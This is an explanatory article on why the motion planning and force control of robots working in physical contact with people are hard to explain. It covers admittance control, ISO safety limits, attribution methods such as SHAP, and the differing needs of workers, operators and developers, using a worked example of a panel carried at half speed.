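# Explaining motion planning and control in robots that touch people

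## How a robot that touches people decides how to move

In physical human-robot interaction, a robot and a person touch, share a load or move within reach of each other. Farajtabar and Charbonneau (2024), in *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, sort it into direct contact (a robot guiding a patient's limb), contact through an object (a handover, a jointly carried load) and proximity without contact. In all three, a computer sets the robot's path, speed, force and stiffness many times a second, while the person sees or feels only the result. Researchers who study how to explain motion planning and control try to give that person, or the engineer who has to fix the robot, the reason for the result. The reason can lie in any of several programs, so it helps to know which program makes which decision.

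### From sensors to motors

A worker and a robot arm bolted to the floor might carry a panel together from a trolley to a frame. Cameras or scanners locate people and obstacles, usually a few tens of times a second. Sensors inside the arm are much faster. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes an arm that returns joint positions, velocities, torques and an estimate of the outside force 1,000 times a second (1 kHz).

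A task plan lists the steps (grip, lift, carry, lower) and changes only when a step ends or fails. For each step, a motion planner computes a path or trajectory from a start to a goal. The controller, a fast feedback loop, turns the planned motion and sensor readings into motor commands. A safety function monitors speed, distance or force, and slows or stops the arm when one of these nears its limit. At the lowest level, the motor drives regulate electric current, commonly more than 10,000 times a second.

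In published systems, the upper layers run at very different rates. *HALO* (2026), a system for humanoid robots that carry objects with people, computes a route once at the start of each episode. A learned policy (a trained model that maps observations to actions) then issues a motion command twice a second, and a 50 Hz controller balances the body and tracks that command until the next one arrives. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) uses a 15 Hz policy above a 1 kHz torque loop. In *AthenaZero*, Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a two-armed robot that throws and catches baseballs. Its control loop also runs at 1 kHz, and planning happens outside that loop so that it doesn't have to meet the loop's deadlines. Correcting a throw after a miss took about 3 seconds of computation, while a catch leaves only 250 to 400 milliseconds to get the arm into place.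 Safety checks also run at controller speed. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) enforce a distance limit inside a 500 Hz loop.

*Wrench-ACT* (2026) argues that force control needs fast updates in the torque loop but not in the policy above it. With a fast torque loop underneath, a policy running at 50 Hz held contact forces without oscillation, because the arm's inertia and damping absorb quick disturbances. The policy's update rate still affected task success, which fell on a connector-insertion task from 80% at 50 Hz to 36% at 30 Hz and 12% at 1 Hz. Each slower rate had only 25 trials, so the individual figures are rough, but the drop is far too large to be noise. If someone asks why the arm pushed so hard at a given moment, the cause may be a policy command issued half a second earlier or a torque-loop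 reaction that took a millisecond.

Separating the planner from the controller makes such questions easier to answer. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a dissertation, points out that a separate planner exposes the intended motion at its interface with the controller, where an engineer can inspect it. When a single policy determines both the task motion and the joint response, it is harder to tell a planning error from a tracking, sensing or hardware error. The interface shows only the planned motion, not why the planner produced it.

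### The planning problem

A configuration is the full set of joint positions that fixes where every part of the robot is. A trajectory ξ is a timed sequence of configurations from the start to the goal, and the planner's problem is to

minimise C(ξ) subject to H(ξ) ≤ 0.

The cost C measures what the designer wants to reduce, such as energy use or jerky motion. H lists the constraints, which are conditions the motion must satisfy, such as avoiding collisions and keeping each joint within its range and each motor within its strength. Each entry of H must be zero or less. For a speed limit of 0.5 m/s, the entry is the trajectory's top speed minus 0.5. If the entry is exactly zero and the limit is keeping the arm from moving faster, the constraint is active, and any accurate explanation of the arm's motion should include it.

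In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues compare the main families of planner. Sampling-based planners draw random configurations, keep the feasible ones and grow them into a tree until a branch reaches the goal. Given enough time, the better versions approach the best possible trajectory, but they struggle with narrow passages and can be very slow.

Search-based planners divide the space of configurations into cells and run a graph search through them. They are fast when there are few joints. But an arm with seven joints, each divided into 10-degree steps over a full turn, has about 78 billion cells, so the search depends heavily on heuristics (rules of thumb for which cell to try next). Coarse cells can also cause the planner to miss a solution or produce less smooth motion.

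Optimisation-based planners start with a guess at the whole trajectory and improve it numerically. They handle many constraints well and are fast when the initial guess is good. They return the best trajectory near that guess, though a better one may exist elsewhere.

So a path can result from the problem (C and H) or from the method. For example, an arm may have gone left of a pillar because the planner's initial guess went left. The planner's output doesn't include this explanation. Brandão and colleagues note that a planner typically returns either a trajectory or a failure message.

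### Two laws for touch

Once a worker is holding the panel, an arm that rigidly followed its planned trajectory would drag the worker along. Controllers for contact therefore let force and motion influence each other. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) reviews the two standard ways of doing this.

Impedance control makes the robot respond to displacement like a chosen spring and damper:

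F = K(x_d − x) + D(v_d − v)

Here x_d and v_d are the desired position and velocity, x and v the actual ones, K the stiffness and D the damping. Morgan and colleagues reached stiffnesses of up to 300 N/m at the hand. If someone holds the robot's hand at that stiffness 5 cm away from a fixed desired position, it pushes back with 15 N, roughly the weight of a 1.5 kg bag. While the hand is still moving away at 0.1 m/s, a damping of 60 N·s/m adds 6 N. K can also differ by direction. Just before a catch, AthenaZero's arm becomes soft along the ball's line of flight and stays stiff across it. K isn't visible in the arm, which is one reason people can learn so little from video about how a robot behaves in contact.

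Admittance control works in the opposite direction. It measures the applied force and moves the robot as a chosen mass and damper would move:

M a + D v = F_human

M is the virtual mass, a the acceleration and D the virtual damping. With a damping of 50 N·s/m, a steady push of 10 N brings the arm to a steady speed of 10/50 = 0.2 m/s. The virtual mass determines how long that takes. With 5 kg, the arm reaches 95% of its final speed in about 0.3 seconds. This version has no spring. *Compliance while resisting* (2025) leaves the spring out because it would pull the arm towards a set position, when the purpose is to let a person steer by hand. *Efficient and Compliant Control Framework for Versatile Human-Humanoid Collaborative Transportation* (2025) keeps a spring in its model of a humanoid sharing a load, and a lower-level controller tracks the motion that the model produces. In a carrying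 task, the admittance law therefore plans part of the motion, with the person's push as one of its inputs.

Designers can make the arm feel lighter by lowering M and D, but only to a point. In *On the Analysis of Stability, Sensitivity and Transparency in Variable Admittance Control*, Tebaldi, Onfiani and Biagiotti (2025) showed that sufficiently low values make a Franka arm oscillate persistently, which they attribute to delays combined with the motors' speed limits. They also survey controllers that change M and D during the task. One raises the damping in proportion to the instability it detects. Another switches to a higher mass and damping when muscle sensors show that the user's arm has stiffened. The robot can therefore feel heavier partway through a task because the user has tensed up, and the user may not know why.

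A small virtual mass does not make a collision gentle either. Morgan and colleagues explain that software can reduce the apparent mass only after it has measured a contact force, so the first instant of an impact depends on the physical arm. Gearing makes this worse because a gearbox multiplies the motor's rotor inertia by the square of the gear ratio, or by 6,400 at the 80:1 ratio common in commercial arms. The researchers argue that such arms rely on programmed safeguards for safety and have to run far below their top speed where contact is likely.

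### Safety limits and where they now stand

Industry mainly uses two kinds of safeguard. One, speed-and-separation monitoring, slows the arm as a person comes closer and stops it before contact. The classical rule assumes that the person keeps walking towards the arm while it reacts and brakes. Parma and colleagues use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 m. An arm approaching at 0.5 m/s needs 0.35 s to react and stop. In that time the person covers 0.56 m and the arm 0.125 m. Adding the margin, the person must be at least 0.935 m away for the arm to move at 0.5 m/s. At 0.70 m the arm may move at only 0.25 m/s, and at 0.49 m it must be stationary. The rule is overly cautious. In a simulated run of 15,000 seconds, a controller that obeyed it averaged 15% of its programmed speed.

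Power-and-force limiting allows a robot to touch people but limits how hard the contact can be. The standards distinguish quasi-static contact, in which a body part is clamped and cannot recoil, from transient contact, in which it is hit and can recoil. The arm's maximum allowed speed depends partly on its effective mass, which is the mass a person would feel if the arm hit them. Effective mass changes with the arm's pose, so the same arm may have to move more slowly in some poses than in others.

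The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) first set out detailed limits for both modes in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. In February 2025 it moved most of those requirements into ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for firms that build robots into workplaces. ISO (2025) also dropped the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only an application can be validated as collaborative. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) traced where the requirements went in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The formulas for separation distance are now in Annex L, which is binding. The force and pressure limits for 29 body regions kept their values and are now in Annex M. That annex is formally informative, meaning not binding, but the main text refers to it and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures. ISO's catalogue still lists ISO/TS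 15066 as published, last confirmed in 2022, and marks it for revision.

The 2025 standard excludes medical and healthcare uses, aids for the physically impaired, lifting people, and use in places open to the public. It covers a factory arm sharing a panel with a worker but not a robot that dresses a patient.

A worker with both hands on the panel cannot keep a protective distance from the arm. The same arm may have to respect a force limit for the worker and a distance limit for somebody walking past, and the worker will feel the effect of both limits.

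### Interpretable, explained, readable

People use "understandable robot" to mean at least three different things. One is interpretable design, which means building the mechanism so that a person can see from it why the robot moves as it does. The admittance law qualifies, because anyone who knows the virtual mass M, the damping D and the applied force can work out the motion. A planner that sends joint targets to the controller is also fairly readable, because the targets have a physical meaning. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* warns that latent commands, which are codes a network has learned, lose that meaning.

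After-the-fact explanation gives a reason for an action the robot has already computed, such as a message that a shelf blocks the path, without changing the mechanism that computed it. Brandão and colleagues want planners that can explain their actions this way. The risk is that a message can sound sensible but name the wrong cause.

Readable motion lets an observer infer a robot's goal or predict its next move from the movement alone, without any message. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) rightly treats this as separate from safety, because an arm can keep its contact forces low and still be hard to anticipate, or move predictably and still hit hard.

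"Transparency" is more confusing. In writing about AI it usually means openness about how a system reaches its outputs, but in haptics, the study of touch, it means that the person hardly feels the robot. Tebaldi and colleagues adapt M and D to maximise transparency in this sense, and Morgan and colleagues use the word for how freely force and velocity pass between the motors and the hand. An arm could be transparent in the haptic sense even if nobody can interpret the policy it runs.

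### A panel at half speed

The worker pushes the panel with a steady force of 20 N. The controller follows the admittance law with a virtual damping of 40 N·s/m, so the panel should move at 20/40 = 0.5 m/s once its speed has settled. Instead, it moves at 0.25 m/s while a bystander stands near the arm's path.

Several causes could slow the arm to 0.25 m/s, and the worker would feel the same heavy panel in each case. A bystander is the obvious explanation, since the separation rule above gives exactly this speed when the arm is heading towards a person 0.70 m away. But the controller could also have doubled its damping to 80 N·s/m after detecting a tremor in the panel, or a faulty force sensor could be reading 10 N. A force limit could impose the same speed because the arm has stretched into a pose with a high effective mass, or the planner could have set a slow approach to the frame.

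A harder push would rule out some explanations. At 30 N, the panel would move at 0.375 m/s if the damping were doubled or the sensor read half the true force, but it would stay at 0.25 m/s under a fixed speed cap. Either result would still have more than one possible explanation, and the worker would have to experiment on a robot with a bystander close by.

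## Why planning and control are harder to explain than perception

People who work on explainable AI (XAI) try to give users the reasons behind an AI system's outputs, and many think their tools work better for perception than for action. Baier, Keane and colleagues write in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, a report on a September 2024 seminar, that the field has mostly explained how a model maps one input to one output. Behaviour that extends over time, such as a robot's work alongside a person, has only recently received attention. Counts of papers give mixed evidence for this.

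### What the reviews count

*Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024) gives the clearest figures for robots. It reviews 22 papers, selected from 803 search results, that each propose a method for generating explanations. The experiments involved navigation in 16 papers, manipulation (work with a robot arm) in 8, decision-making in 8, perception in 3 and interaction in 1, with many papers counted under several skills. Low-level control isn't a category, so a paper on why an arm pushed back with 15 N would have to go under manipulation.

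Eighteen of the 22 papers used only simulation. The four that used a physical robot all involved manipulation, but most of the methods use task-level information such as event logs, maps, or behaviour trees (diagrams of a robot's steps and the conditions for each). These methods suit questions like "why did you take that corridor?" or "why did you pick up the cup first?".

The low count for perception is weak evidence of how good the tools for explaining it are. The search terms required a word such as "robot", and the reviewers excluded papers whose main aim was something other than explaining autonomous robots. The review would therefore rarely include a paper on explaining an object detector, even if many robots used that detector.

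Driving research allows a fairer comparison because self-driving cars also have perception, planning and control. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) sorts papers by module, and its summary tables list 36 methods for planning and prediction, 22 for perception, 20 for end-to-end systems (a single network that covers several modules) and 2 for control. The review calls control "consistently more neglected" than the rest.

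By these counts, only control lags behind. But the planning count is inflated by methods that predict what other road users will do or whether an accident is likely. Going by the tasks in the tables, about 15 of the 36 deal with the car's own route, trajectory or choice of action. The two control papers are also weak evidence of progress. One maps a neural controller's output onto a set of safe commands through steps an engineer can follow. The other groups the response signals of a neural position controller into clusters, and Kuznietsov and colleagues criticize the paper for not specifying the network. Both methods ran only in simulation, without a user study.

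This hasn't changed much in newer work. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies of technical systems that explain themselves and found mostly concepts, with few working implementations. Their review covers far more than robots, so it can't show how planning and control compare with perception in robots. For neural networks, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports little interpretability work in robotics compared with vision and language.

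Work on explaining planning and control lags behind work on explaining perception in fewer areas than people often suggest. Perception has more ready-made explanation tools, which come from image classification, but they are mainly for cameras. Kuznietsov and colleagues found far less work on explaining perception from laser scanners. Robotics has a fair number of papers on explaining routes and discrete choices, but few on explaining continuous motion and force, which are most of what a person holding one end of a panel will notice.

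### How attribution works on an image

The inherited tools are mainly attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a model's output. For example, if a network gives the label "person" a score of 0.90 for a photograph of a worker in a helmet and an orange vest, an attribution method scores how much each part of the photograph contributed to that 0.90.

A saliency map shows how sensitive an image network's output score is to each pixel. For a pixel with brightness p and a score s, the method computes the derivative ∂s/∂p, the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter, and colours the pixel by the size of that derivative. Grad-CAM, a popular related method, uses the activity in a late layer of the network and highlights broader regions. Occlusion is a cruder method that covers one patch of the image and measures how far the score falls.

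LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the network's internals. It cuts the image into patches, greys out random selections of them and records the network's score for each altered picture. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, normally counting pictures closer to the original more heavily. Suppose only the vest and the helmet matter. The score is 0.10 with both greyed out, 0.60 with only the vest visible, 0.50 with only the helmet visible and 0.90 with both visible. If all four pictures count equally, the explanation is a weight of 0.45 for the vest and 0.35 for the helmet. *eXplainable AI for data driven control* (Porcari, Materassi and Formentin, 2025) describes LIME more formally as replacing the complicated model with a linear one and reporting its coefficients.

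SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It reveals the patches one at a time, measures how much each adds to the score, and averages the results over every possible order. The vest adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after the helmet, so its share is 0.45. The helmet adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after the vest, so its share is 0.35. The shares add up to 0.80, the difference in score between the grey picture and the full one. Ten patches have 3,628,800 possible orders, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of them.

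LIME and SHAP agree in this small example, but they may not on a real image. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that SHAP can give results inconsistent with those of other attribution methods, that heat maps can be fragile, and that a high importance score doesn't establish a cause. Attribution therefore has problems even in perception, but there a viewer can check it. The output has a name, such as "person", and the scores apply to things the viewer can see. If the highest scores for "person" fall on a trolley wheel, even an untrained viewer can tell that something is wrong with the network or the map.

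### The same scores for seven torques

For an arm with seven joints, the controller's inputs at one instant might be seven joint positions, seven joint velocities and six numbers for the force and torque at the hand. Its outputs would be seven joint torques. Any of the same attribution methods would return 20 scores for each torque, or 140 in total, which at 1 kHz makes 140,000 scores a second. One score might attribute 2 N·m of the torque at joint 2 to the position of joint 4. This could be correct, but the worker can do nothing with it, and even an engineer would struggle to judge whether it looks right.

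Greying out part of an image to test its importance has no obvious counterpart for a robot's joint angles and forces. Setting a joint angle to zero gives the arm another pose, with its own load from gravity, rather than hiding the joint. Replacing the angle with its average gives a different pose and different importance scores. Changing one input alone can also create an impossible state, such as a large contact force at the hand when nothing is touching it.

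The problem remains even with only two inputs for the panel, the worker's push of 20 N and the presence of the bystander. The panel moves at 0.5 m/s when the worker pushes and no bystander is near, and at 0.25 m/s when the worker pushes and the bystander triggers the speed cap. Without a push it doesn't move, whether or not the bystander is there. For these four cases, SHAP attributes +0.375 m/s to the push and −0.125 m/s to the bystander.

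The bystander causes the entire 0.25 m/s loss of speed that the worker wants explained. SHAP attributes only half of that loss to the bystander because it averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added, and in half of them the bystander comes before the push, when there is no speed to lose. A saliency map gives the push a score of zero because pushing slightly harder doesn't change the speed while the cap holds, even though the panel would stop without the push.

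Both methods calculate correctly, but the results address questions the worker didn't ask. An engineer can fix the SHAP result by comparing the actual case with "same push, no bystander", which attributes the full −0.25 m/s to the bystander. But nearly all of the explanation then comes from the engineer's choice of comparison.

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) cites a 2021 conference paper that applied SHAP to a robot arm moving a lever. SHAP always produces numbers, but whether people can use them to understand why the arm moved as it did depends on several features of control that image classification mostly lacks.

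### Continuous outputs and short time scales

A classifier chooses from a list of labels, so people can ask questions such as "why a person rather than a trolley?". They can ask the same kind of question about a task planner, because its steps have names. A controller that outputs 0.25 m/s could have output 0.26 or 0.249, but nobody has a name for these alternatives or a reason to ask about them. Brandão and colleagues similarly argue that few explanation methods for task planning carry over to motion planning, because motion planning deals with continuous spaces.

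Researchers can add names by hand. In driving, many explainable planners work with manoeuvres, such as lane changes, instead of steering angles. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) does something similar for a small wheeled robot that avoids obstacles. It splits the trajectory into phases and fits rules for each phase using the distance and direction of both the target and the obstacle. In these rules, the robot turns more sharply when the obstacle is closer to straight ahead, as a driver would expect.

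That works well because turning is a single output with a familiar meaning. Fewer words describe contact as clearly. "Stiff", "heavy" and "sluggish" come close, but a panel can feel heavy because of its virtual mass, its damping or a speed cap. *ConceptTree* (2026) lists further obstacles in manipulation, including changing scenes, fine interactions between objects and strong dependence on earlier events. It warns that explanations of such tasks may not match the logic that produced the decision.

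Timing makes it harder to name the decision being explained. A person needs about 0.2 seconds to react to a touch, and a 1 kHz controller issues 200 commands in that time. Speaking a ten-word explanation takes about 4 seconds, or 4,000 commands. The explanation can't be about one command, so somebody has to decide which stretch of motion counts as "the decision". Baier and colleagues find that existing methods tend either to explain a single isolated action or to summarise a whole policy in terms too general to help. The phases in the wheeled-robot work are a sensible middle course, but an obstacle gives a turn a clear beginning and end, which a gradual stiffening during a carry may lack.

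Half of the 22 methods that Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues reviewed give explanations in real time. The causal methods, which look for what caused a behaviour, generally give theirs after the behaviour has finished. That is fine for an engineer reading a log, but a worker already leaning into the panel needs the explanation sooner.

### Feedback, with a person inside it

When a network labels a photograph "person", the label has no effect on the photograph. A controller's output moves the arm, the movement changes the sensor readings, and those readings determine the next output. In the notation of Porcari and colleagues, the next state of the system is

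x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)),

where x(k) is the state at step k and u(k) is the controller's command, which itself depends on measurements of the system. They argue that standard XAI methods miss this dependence because most of those methods explain static predictions.

If someone holds the robot arm's hand 5 cm from the desired position and the arm pushes back with 15 N, an attribution method would correctly attribute the push to the 5 cm displacement. But the hand got there through hundreds of earlier commands, each responding to the displacement left by the one before. Someone who asks why the arm is pushing probably wants to know what started this, and a score for the present instant doesn't cover those earlier events. Some controllers also choose commands based on predicted events, so part of the reason for an action may be an event that never happens.

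Feedback also makes counterfactuals harder to test. An engineer can find out what a classifier would do without the orange vest by altering the image and running the network again, but finding out what the arm would have done without the bystander means rerunning the whole carry. This is because the arm would have moved faster, the panel would have been somewhere else a second later, and every reading after that would have been different.

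In physical interaction the rerun also needs a model of the worker, because people adjust their force to what they feel. If the damping has doubled to 80 N·s/m and the worker still wants to move the panel at 0.5 m/s, they have to push with 40 N, twice as hard as before. A record of the panel's speed would show nothing unusual. The explanation "The panel moved at 0.5 m/s because you pushed with 40 N" would be true but unhelpful, since the worker pushed that hard because the panel resisted more.

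The user can also change how the robot behaves. Some controllers, for example, raise the virtual mass and damping when the user's arm stiffens, so the user is part of the cause of the behaviour they are asking about. An explanation that treats the user's force as an outside input, like the pixels of a photograph, omits the robot's effect on that force.

### Many motions for one task, and a role for chance

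Six numbers specify the position and orientation of a robot's hand. An arm with seven joints has one more joint than it needs to set them, so its elbow can usually swing through an arc while the hand stays still. If the elbow moves towards a worker while the robot carries a panel, carrying the panel doesn't explain why, because the hand could have followed the same route with the elbow elsewhere.

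The reason is easier to see in a simpler machine, an arm on a rail that has to move its hand forward by 10 cm. The base can slide by q₁ and the arm can extend by q₂, and any pair that adds up to 10 cm will do. If the software minimises q₁² + q₂², each part moves 5 cm. If the designer gives extension four times the weight, the software minimises q₁² + 4q₂², so the base slides 8 cm and the arm extends 2 cm. The hand moves the same way in both cases. If somebody standing near the rail asks why the base came so far towards them, the explanation is the weight of 4 that the designer put in the cost function.

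These choices can affect what the worker feels. Under a force limit, the permitted speed varies with the arm's pose, so an elbow position that the software chose to reduce joint motion slightly could slow the whole carry.

An explanation of a trained classifier can also usually ignore chance, since the same picture normally gets the same label. A sampling-based planner, however, may return different paths for the same scene. Suppose it goes to the left of a trolley in 55 runs out of 100 and to the right in the other 45. The trolley explains why the arm turned, but nothing in the scene explains why it went left on a particular run. When Brandão and colleagues asked motion-planning experts why a planner had returned a worse path than the best available, "because of chance" was among the replies. An engineer can get the same path every time by fixing the seed of the random-number generator,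 but the choice between left and right is still due to chance.

Optimisation-based planners have a similar but less random problem. Their starting guess can leave them in a local minimum, a path better than its neighbours but not the best overall. An honest explanation then has to mention the guess. That helps an engineer, who can change it, but a worker learns very little from hearing that the arm took the long way round "because of its initialisation".

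### Several layers at once

Even a perfect explanation of one program may fail to explain a robot's motion, because several programs produce the motion together. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a taxi-planning system in which one learned module picks goals, a conventional planner works out how to reach them, and another learned module carries out the individual actions. The planner has enough information for highly reliable explanations, but the module that carries out the actions provides none. The scoresheet grades the parts separately, with "High" for the truthfulness of the planner's explanations and "Not Applicable" for the learned part. This is reasonable for a scoresheet, but a passenger who asks why the taxi braked would still get a reliable explanation of the plan, even though the plan may not have caused the braking.

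Errors also pass from one layer to the next. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception system had misclassified the situation, and the planner then began to pull over when it should have kept the car still. An investigator who looked only at the planner might find that it had responded normally to a wrong description of the world.

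Layers can also hide each other's effects. Suppose a speed cap of 0.25 m/s and a doubled damping of 80 N·s/m are both in force during the carry. With a push of 20 N, either is enough to hold the panel at 0.25 m/s. If an engineer removes only the cap, the speed stays the same, because 20/80 is 0.25. If the engineer restores only the normal damping, the cap still holds the panel at 0.25 m/s. Occlusion tests one cause at a time, so it would suggest that neither matters. The panel returns to 0.5 m/s only when the engineer removes the cap and restores the normal damping together. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it can occur in a robot with a controller and a separate safety function.

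### Three causes of the same speed

Doubled damping and a speed cap aren't the only things that could hold the panel at 0.25 m/s under a push of 20 N. At the normal damping of 40 N·s/m, a guide force of 10 N against the push would do it too, because (20 − 10)/40 = 0.25. A guide force is a programmed force that steers a load towards a permitted route or away from a forbidden area, and the arm might apply one near the frame. Trying other pushes separates the three causes:

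| Cause | Speed at 10 N | Speed at 20 N | Speed at 30 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping of 80 N·s/m | 0.125 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.375 m/s |
| Opposing guide force of 10 N | 0 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Speed cap of 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

A push of 30 N gives three different speeds, but so does easing off to 10 N, which seems the safer test when a bystander is nearby.

Either test works only if nothing else changes in the meantime. If the cap comes from the separation rule, it rises as the bystander moves away. Suppose the bystander steps back from 0.70 m to about 0.81 m just as the worker goes from 20 N to 30 N. The rule would then allow 0.375 m/s, the same speed as if the damping had doubled. The worker would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the damping had increased.

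Mixtures are also possible. A damping of 60 N·s/m with a guide force of 5 N gives 0.25 m/s at 20 N and about 0.42 m/s at 30 N, and the second speed fits none of the rows. A force sensor that reads half the true force still looks like doubled damping at every push.

An engineer with access to the arm's internal values could identify the damping, the guide force and the cap without experiments, because the software uses all three to compute the motion. A faulty sensor is harder to identify, because its wrong reading looks like any other reading. This raises the question of whether the arm is hard to understand or just doesn't report what it is doing.

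### Are classical controllers opaque?

There is a good case that planning and control are not harder to explain than perception. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system interpretable if a reasonably experienced user can understand its output and the causal process behind it. The admittance law easily meets this definition, and so does an impedance controller, which adds a spring force to a damper force. SHAP, applied to the impedance controller with a baseline of no displacement and no motion, would return the same two forces but take more computation.

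Porcari and colleagues explain a black-box controller by approximating it near a particular trajectory with a linear model, because engineers have well-developed ways to interpret such models. From the model's coefficients, engineers can tell whether the system is stable and how quickly it responds. So a simple classical controller is already the kind of model that an explanation method is meant to produce.

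Brandão and colleagues describe motion planners as "typically black boxes" because they give no reasons for their output, although an engineer can still open the code and follow each step. A deep network is more opaque, because someone can inspect every one of its millions of parameters and still not know why it gave a particular output.

If the trouble with classical control is mostly that the robot doesn't tell people what it is doing, the remedy is fairly simple. The arm could display "Speed limited to 0.25 m/s: person 0.70 m away". The software already contains every value in that message, so no attribution method has to estimate anything. Beyer and colleagues make the compatible point that, for technical systems in general, explaining behaviour to a user doesn't always require opening a black box.

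This argument can be taken too far, though. Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that a system whose parts are all readable may still be too large for anyone to trace. A controller with seven joints, damping that changes during the task, a guide force and a safety function is a modest example. Each equation fits on one line, but working out which ones mattered over two seconds of carrying means going through 2,000 cycles, and cases like the doubled damping hidden behind a speed cap can't be worked out by reading alone. Beyer and colleagues also hold that disclosing internal processes isn't in itself an explanation, since the user still has to work out what those processes mean.

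Readable equations don't show why their parameters have particular values. If an engineer tried several damping values and settled on 40 N·s/m because they preferred it, the code contains the 40 but not the reason for it. Porcari and colleagues propose recovering the trade-off that such a setting implies, which they consider useful for controllers that engineers tuned by trial and error.

For the panel, the communication view seems mostly right. The controller and the speed cap are simple, and a message built from values they already use would help the worker more than any heat map. The view is less convincing for planners, because chance or a starting guess may have determined the path and the software may keep no record of the alternatives. It largely fails for a learned policy that turns camera images into joint commands, because there may be no damping value or active limit to report.

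## Choosing what to explain, to whom and when

The panel-carrying arm could explain its half speed in terms of the separation rule, the admittance law or the planner's cost function. Each explanation could be accurate but useless to the worker. The engineer's first step is to decide who will use the explanation, what that person needs to do with it and how long they have.

### Who needs the explanation

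A person in contact with a robot often has only a second or two to decide whether to push harder, ease off, wait or let go. A worker who knows that the robot's arm has slowed for somebody nearby also knows that pushing harder won't help. A patient being dressed by a robot has fewer options, since pulling an arm out of a half-fitted sleeve takes time. The patient probably needs to know what the robot will do next and how to stop it more than why it made its last movement.

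A bystander has to decide whether to step back, perhaps without training or any idea what the task is. In the panel example, the bystander is also the person best placed to end the slowdown, but probably doesn't know they are causing it.

The operator, who runs or maintains the robot on site, has to decide whether it is working normally, needs help or needs repair. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, give the example of a robot that fails to pick up a screw. If the screw is too far away, somebody has to move the container. If something is blocking the camera, moving the container may not help. An operator who is told only "I could not pick up the screw" can't know whether to move the container.

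A developer has to reproduce the behaviour and change it, so they need the cost weights, random seed and software version, and can spend days studying them. An accident investigator has to establish which component caused a motion, perhaps months later and after the robot has been repaired. A message that the arm displayed at the time is useful evidence, but it may give the wrong cause, so the investigator also needs the recorded values.

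### What planning experts want explained

For developers, the most direct evidence is the questionnaire that Brandão and colleagues sent to motion-planning experts in their own network, who passed it on to others. Thirty-one people responded, and the 29 with enough experience (at least a year, with a median of four) answered the main questions. The researchers identified five things that need explaining:

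- failure: why the planner found no path
- unexpected motion: why it chose motion A and not motion B
- computation time: why it took so long
- cost: why the cost isn't lower
- constraint conflict: why one constraint clashes with another

The researchers asked about failure and unexpected motion in the questionnaire, so it is not surprising that both are on the list. The experts added computation time and cost, and the researchers inferred constraint conflict from comments on sample explanations.

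The experts' explanations fell into four types. Method-centred explanations cite a limitation of the planner, such as drawing too few samples. Problem-centred ones cite a feature of the task, such as an obstacle that fills the space the arm needs. Visualisation-centred ones show the reason visually, for instance by marking where the path a person expected becomes impossible. In the fourth type, the expert admits that the reason is unknown.

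In the questionnaire, the experts gave most of the method-centred explanations when asked for typical reasons for failures and odd motions. When asked which explanations would be useful for a planner to generate, they cited features of the problem, such as clutter or an object that isn't close enough. But a message about clutter, though easier to use, would be wrong if the arm took a long route because of the planner's starting guess.

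Seven of the 29 participants wanted explanations to suggest what to change, such as moving an object 2 cm closer. Participants also repeatedly asked for deeper causes. One expert objected that "runtime is usually a symptom, not a cause of the problem" and wanted to know which constraint was hard to meet. Opinions about who would benefit from an explanation depended on the message. One participant thought a comparison of two paths' costs would help a new user but be trivial to an expert, while another thought a message about the starting guess suited experts better.

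Twenty-six of the 29 respondents were university faculty, postdocs or PhD students, and one worked in industry. Their answers are a good guide to debugging needs, but we can learn little from them about what someone holding a panel wants to know.

### What users and cobot workers want

People mostly want explanations when a robot does something they didn't expect. Wachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, showed 186 participants 16 videos covering seven types of situation, from successful interactions to errors and things the robot couldn't do, and asked whether and how the robot should communicate. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded. Apologising or asking for help suited far fewer situations. The study found no significant correlations between these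 preferences and personal factors such as general attitude to robots.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports a similar pattern for robots that help clean a kitchen. The more an action surprised people, the more they wanted an explanation. They preferred concise explanations that stated the robot's intention and the circumstances that mattered to its decision.

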